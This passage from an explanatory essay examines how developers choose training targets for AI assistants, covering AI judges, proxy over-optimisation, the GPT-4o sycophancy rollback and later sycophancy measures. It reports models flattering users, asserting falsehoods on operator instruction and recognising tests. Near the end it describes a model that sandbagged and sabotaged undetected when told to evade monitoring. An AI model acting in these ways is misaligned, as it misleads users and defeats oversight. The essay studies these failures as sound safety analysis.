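Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert.

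These results are encouraging for a subject on which Americans disagree so strongly. But participants judged the process soon after taking part, so the 89 per cent figure itself reflects immediate approval. They may also have called a change wise because it sounded admirable in a story. A stronger test would ask them again after some months, and ask people who had gone through such a change whether they were glad of it. The results also cover only the graph, so they don't show how an assistant trained on it would behave.

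Developers have started to consult the public too, in a simpler way. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed some proposed rules and its models' behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* cautions that these studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views. Commenting on rules takes people far less time than rating thousands of answers, so this method is also easier to use at scale. However, an AI judge will usually then have to apply the rules to each request.

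### Whether the judge must already know the answer

Critics can object that using an AI judge as a substitute for reflection is circular. Suppose the judge decides that Ruth would endorse the candid answer B if she thought the matter through. If developers can compare this with what people in her position conclude after real reflection, they already have the considered judgements that the judge was supposed to supply. Otherwise, they are trusting the judge to know what value learning was meant to discover.

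When the problem is volume, the objection is weaker than it looks, because developers can check the judge against a sample of people's considered judgements. Suppose they collect 400 judgements at 20 minutes each, which takes about 133 hours, and the judge agrees with 80 per cent of them. Its true rate of agreement on similar requests is then probably between 76 and 84 per cent. If that is good enough, the judge can decide the other 10,600 comparisons. The procedure isn't circular, because the judge is extending a standard that people supplied.

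Sampling works less well for the other two problems. If the work is too difficult for people to assess, their verdicts can't be used to check the judge's. If reasonable people disagree after reflection, developers have to decide whose verdicts go into the sample.

A high rate of agreement can also hide a dangerous pattern in a judge's errors. A judge might agree with people 90 per cent of the time but favour the warmer answer whenever it is wrong. Strong training against that judge would push the assistant towards the warm answers that the judge wrongly prefers. Developers should therefore repeat the check on answers the assistant writes after training, since these may be very different from the original sample.

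Defenders of AI judges have a more ambitious reply, that the judge has already learned what people would endorse. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about advice, regret and self-deception. If we ask one what a good friend would tell Ruth, its answer will probably mention the cancellations. Sam Marks likewise expected AI systems to have little trouble imitating human value judgements. On this view, developers only need to get the judge to use what it has learned, rather than discover what people would endorse.

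### What happened when judges had to be supportive

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how well such pointing works. They started with a list of 3,602 values that researchers had compiled from real conversations with an AI. From it they chose 20 prosocial values that might lead a judge to reward sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric, or set of criteria for grading answers, for each value. They asked it only for criteria that captured the value, and did not mention sycophancy.

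Some of the rubrics equated the value they covered with agreeing with the user. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. The social harmony rubric included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired rubric that suppressed it by rewarding its conceptual opposite.

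The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on each rubric. For every request, the copy wrote several answers, the judge scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave each copy about 3,300 messages in which a user invited agreement with a doubtful claim, and counted how often it agreed when it should have objected.

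Models trained to the emphasised values did so 39.88 per cent of the time, compared with 36.93 per cent for models trained to the suppressed ones. This difference of 2.95 percentage points grew steadily during training:

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement | Difference in agreeableness (scale of 0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.07 points | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.66 points | 0.09 |
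| 1,000 | 2.95 points | 0.17 |

Claude Opus has surely learned that a supportive friend sometimes tells people they are wrong. Yet when the researchers asked it for criteria of supportiveness, some of the criteria it wrote discouraged telling people so. A model can therefore have learned what people value and still write a poor standard for a judge, because the word meant to elicit that knowledge elicits something shallower. The judge then applies the standard thousands of times, and training reinforces the result.

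This result calls for caution because the researchers selected the 20 values to find the effect. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, some of the differences went the other way. They also say their figures don't measure how common or large the problem is in deployed systems. The effect was modest too. A judge with a neutral rubric produced inappropriate agreement 37.89 per cent of the time, and emphasising even the selected values added only about 2 percentage points. Most of the small model's sycophancy was therefore present whichever rubric the judge used.

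The effect also depended on the value. Emphasising supportiveness instead of suppressing it raised inappropriate agreement by 5.98 points, twice the average. Of the 20 values, only mentorship did not raise the rate above the neutral level when emphasised. That may be because people expect a mentor to correct them, although a single exception could easily be chance. If this explanation is right, developers can improve an AI judge considerably by choosing better words.

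None of the 20 values was reflective endorsement itself. Researchers could write a rubric instructing the judge to choose the answer the user would prefer after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter over, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work. They could find out by training one model with such a rubric and another with a neutral one, then comparing both with the verdicts of people who had actually learned the facts and thought the matter over. Without those people, a rubric that mentioned reflection might only lead the judge to prefer answers that sound thoughtful.

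### Why people still have to check

Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, who study how people and AI can oversee AI systems together, defend a role for people on principle. They accept that people often judge badly when rushed, inexpert or poorly motivated, but argue that human input defines alignment, even where it is hard to elicit. A value is a human value only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's action under the best conditions for judging it, the action is not aligned with human values, however confident the AI is.

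They suggest a way to draw up principles that combines several of the methods above. Carefully chosen and trained people discuss questions, and an AI turns their answers into a draft constitution, with examples of what it would do in particular situations. The people criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. The AI may also point out where their criticisms contradict each other or what they said earlier. This helps with volume because it uses people's time on the questions where it matters most, and the discussion may resolve some disagreements. The examples also make the task easier, since most people can judge a reply to Ruth more confidently than a general statement about candour.

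A critic replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what such a committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. People would have to test them, and keep testing them, because values change and an AI might behave differently once it was in use. This is a good answer, and it allows people to be less involved as evidence accumulates, just as 400 careful judgements can be used to check thousands of automatic ones.

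The claim that human input defines alignment leaves developers to decide which human input to use. It rules out actions that nobody would endorse, but not flattery, which Ruth endorsed when she pressed the thumbs-up button and her uncle endorses after careful thought. To exclude Ruth's endorsement and keep her uncle's, developers have to specify the best conditions for judging, which means choosing the facts and the procedure in the definition of reflective endorsement. The committee could debate that choice before any drafting began. If it left the choice to the AI, it would be reviewing the draft under conditions set by the system it was supposed to check.

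## Whether an imperfect target is good enough

Telling Ruth about cancellations doesn't require settling the ideal conditions for reflection first. Defenders of the target-choice argument can therefore answer the restatement reply by lowering the standard for the target. On this view, a safe assistant needs only a target close enough to what people would endorse that training on it does limited harm, and people who can find and correct the remaining errors. This makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy, but only if small errors in a target stay small under training and somebody notices them in time.

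### Leaving the reflection to people

Paul Christiano thought that inferring people's goals would be hard even with unlimited data about their behaviour, but suggested that developers might not need to. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on Arbital, he describes ambitious value learning as learning what a person ultimately wants, including her preferences about the distant future, well enough that an AI could keep pursuing it after her death. Narrow value learning means learning what she is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

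An ambitious assistant would try to work out whether Ruth would lead a better life as a baker, and might then pursue plans she would never have chosen. A narrow assistant would learn that she wants a launch announcement by Friday and a business that pays its bills. It would draft the announcement, point out the cancellations and leave the rest to her.

Christiano thinks narrow help can achieve more than it first appears. Some of people's present goals are very general, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding better what they want. An assistant could pursue these goals with all its ability, without guessing what people would want after reflection. It could also correct mistakes in people's deliberation. People with good assistants might carry out very sophisticated plans while asking only for help with the next step.

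A narrow target still needs a rule for deciding when a person's present wish is a mistake. When Ruth writes the plan, she wants both praise and a business that survives, and no honest answer gives her both. Christiano lets the assistant correct errors that the person could recognise as errors. This is reflective endorsement on a small scale. The facts F are the few an assistant can mention, and the procedure R is a moment's thought.

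The small version is much more practical because the assistant can check it with the real Ruth. The assistant tells her how often subscribers cancel, and within a minute she either sees the problem or explains why it doesn't apply. Nobody has to simulate a wiser Ruth or decide whether she should talk to her sister or her bank manager first.

But some people won't recognise a serious error even when they hear about it, like the Claude users who kept their false beliefs after suffering for them. Ruth might also see nothing wrong with preferring comfort to candour, in which case a narrow assistant would go on comforting her. Narrow value learning still needs an error model, even though it doesn't have to settle how she should live. Christiano himself doubts that narrow value learning is enough in the long run, because a sufficiently clever machine will make plans that improve on human ones in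 ways people can't easily recognise.

### Well-being as the target

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a different target for conversations about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. They want developers to offer at least one mode optimised for the user's well-being, meaning how much an interaction supports her long-term functioning and life outcomes. Users would choose the mode themselves. Ruth could ask for a concierge that does what she says, a collaborator that thinks with her or a coach that challenges her, and she could overrule it or switch at any time.

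In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and a rater who saw only that answer would approve. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could detect this, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what happened to people afterwards, for example how much they regretted.

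One clear advantage of well-being over reflective endorsement is that psychologists already have tested questionnaires for parts of it. Most people also agree about the worst outcomes, so an assistant that encourages people to ruin themselves should score badly on well-being. The score is less helpful where people disagree about what makes a life go well. Ruth might report lower satisfaction with her life a year after her bakery closes and still be glad she tried. Anderson and colleagues decline to commit to one philosophical account of well-being, and they acknowledge that the long-term objective "still has to be specified upstream". Lower regret is also a doubtful measure, since some people never recognise bad advice as bad.

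They answer the charge of paternalism mainly by letting users choose the mode, although they accept that defaults and labels would still steer people. But the choice is itself a stated preference, and the people who most need a coach may pick the concierge. The proposal is also untested, so nobody knows whether a model trained this way would improve anyone's life.

### What happens to anything the target omits

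Each of these targets misses something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much the omission matters when an AI optimises what the target does include as hard as it can. In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and she is better off when any of them increases. The AI receives a proxy, a substitute objective that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so the AI can't increase every attribute at once.

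"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that, under two conditions, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the AI optimises it. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns and costs don't shrink towards zero. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

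Suppose, for example, that an answer's pleasantness and soundness always add up to 2, and that an amount x of either is worth 1 − e^(−x) to Ruth. Soundness is negative when the answer misleads her. The proxy measures only pleasantness.

| Pleasantness | Soundness | Proxy score | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.77 |
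| 4 | −2 | 0.98 | −5.41 |

The proxy works at first because a little warmth improves a sound but dry answer. By the last row, the assistant gains 0.03 on the proxy while Ruth loses 4.64. Developers who checked only the first two rows would have thought the proxy was a good target.

The theorem is less damaging to the optimist's case than it looks. There is a limit to how misleading an answer can be, and if soundness cannot fall below −1 in the example, the loss stops at −0.77. Developers also usually penalise drift from the starting model, so they don't optimise without limit. Most importantly, the theorem concerns attributes that the proxy ignores altogether. If the proxy in the example gives soundness half its proper weight, full optimisation leaves Ruth with 1.22, almost the best possible. If it gives soundness a tenth of its proper weight, she gets 0.72, only slightly worse than with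 the original answer. A crude target that includes everything important may therefore be safer than a precise one that leaves something important out.

However, including everything is not always enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a reward that is correct except that it slightly rewards a means as if it were an end. For example, suppose an assistant earns 20 points when Ruth's business succeeds, after which she needs no advice for a year, but by mistake it also earns 1 point for each week that she keeps asking for help. Success brings about 0.4 points a week on average and endless consultation brings 1, so an assistant that maximises its average reward will never let her succeed, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the correct one.

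### Updating the objective

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to stop the AI from changing anything the proxy leaves out, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the example, the assistant could then make its answers warmer only if they stayed equally sound. This is difficult in practice because nobody has listed the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. People choose the attributes where a small improvement currently matters most, let the AI work for a short time, and choose again. This remedy assumes that the AI is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only to obtain more of what the proxy rewards. Without that assumption, the AI might sacrifice an enormous amount of one attribute for a trivial gain in another, and the safest course would be to switch it off immediately. With it, each round makes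 things better as long as the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective.

For Ruth's answers, pleasantness is the right proxy at the start, when a little more of it is worth about seven times as much as a little more soundness. By the second row of the table, the two matter equally, so the developers should stop. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but it requires the assumptions of both.

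This is the best theoretical support for settling for an imperfect target. The people who revise the objective need only say what would help most now. For example, a reader doesn't need a theory of the good life to see that an answer to Ruth needs more substance. But the remedy assumes that the people revising the objective judge the current situation correctly, and that the AI neither sways their judgement nor stops them from changing the objective.

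Experiments on over-optimisation show a similar rise and fall. In a 2023 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised an assistant against a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, it roughly followed

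true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. (This β is again a new quantity.) The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

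These results concern the gap between a reward model and its judge. More data can narrow that gap, but not the gap between the judge's verdict and what people would endorse on reflection. Shapira and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can amplify a small bias in its raters.

### How OpenAI corrected GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 tested whether developers can notice a bad target and correct it. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

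The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

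The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Optimists can fairly point out that OpenAI reversed the error within about five days of starting the release, and that nobody needed a definition of reflective endorsement to recognise it. It helped that the flattery was plain in the text of the answers and that the company still had the old model.

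The warning about the sycophantic update came from testers who had absorbed OpenAI's written principles and relied on their own taste, not from users' approval ratings. The new signal based on those ratings had helped to cause the problem, and trial users' reactions had favored releasing the update. People could correct the target only because they had another standard to compare it with. If OpenAI had trusted users' ratings alone, it might have taken the sycophantic version for an improvement.

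A correction after release can also come too late for the people affected. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people. Someone who resigned on its advice, for example, would not have got the job back when OpenAI restored the old model.

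In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring the target closer to hindsight ratings, which have weaknesses when an assistant keeps talking to the person who rates it. In its second account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its reviews of new models, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when users reacted well.

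### Whether sycophancy has fallen

OpenAI's later figures suggest that restoring the old model removed only part of the sycophancy. UNN's *Artificial intelligence is beginning to argue with humans* reports that the rate of sycophantic answers in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. UNN also reports that sycophancy in ordinary use fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones.

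GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the GPT-4o in this comparison was presumably the restored version or a successor. OpenAI fixed the sudden increase in flattery within days, but the ordinary level lasted until the next model. People notice a change in an assistant more easily than a fault it has always had.

Developers now report on sycophancy, mostly using their own tests, in system cards, the documents on safety testing that accompany new models. In 2025 Anthropic included a separate section on sycophancy in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 and reported that its three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, describes that model as less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and leading competitors, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a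 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise at the user too much. A developer who counted only sycophantic answers would have missed this increase. A better target might have been expected to create a new fault like this, though here it seems much smaller than the improvement.

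Progress on sycophancy also doesn't necessarily extend to honesty in general. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. When a system prompt instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. Obeying an operator in this way differs from flattering a user, but in both cases the model puts someone's wishes ahead of the truth.

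Some outside evidence supports the companies' claims. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, who found that GPT-5.2 responded much more safely than GPT-4o. It also cites the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies cover only the more dangerous kinds of agreement, so they don't directly confirm the figures for everyday flattery.

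Sycophancy has therefore probably fallen a good deal since GPT-4o, but nobody can say by how much. Different companies' percentages aren't comparable, because each chooses its own prompts and decides what counts as too much agreement. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

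It also matters which part of sycophancy has decreased. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the models behind the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT to make answers shorter and less flattering. Answers should now begin less often by calling the question excellent. Many people will like that, but it would not help Ruth if the rest of the answer still approved of her plan. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped most of the detailed style rules from its *Model Spec* so that the tone can adapt to each person's preferences. Whether this reduces sycophancy will depend on how the model distinguishes a preference about tone from a wish to hear good news.

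### Errors that people cannot see

Anyone could recognise GPT-4o's flattery. Mistakes in a five-year forecast with several thousand cells are harder to find, and training on human approval may hide them further. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making the model better at the task.

As developers correct the faults they can see, hidden faults make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an assistant has 100 faults, 80 that people can see and 20 that they can't. Each year, its developers fix half of the visible ones. After four years, 5 visible and 20 hidden faults remain. The developers have recorded a fall of 94 per cent, but the true fall is 75 per cent, and four in five of the remaining faults are hidden. If training also rewards faults that are hard to notice, the number of hidden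 faults will grow.

Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but they have limits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Because Astra was following instructions, these results don't show that it behaves this way with ordinary users. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

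Developers can estimate what share of flaws their reviewers miss by planting some themselves. They might insert 50 known flaws into financial forecasts and ask reviewers, with or without an AI critic, to find them. If the reviewers find 20, they probably notice about 40 per cent of similar flaws, so the developers know how far to trust a review that finds none. The planted flaws have to resemble the ones a trained model would produce, which may be subtler. The method also works only for errors that everyone accepts as errors, such as a missing cancellation rate, and not for mistakes about how much Ruth should value security.
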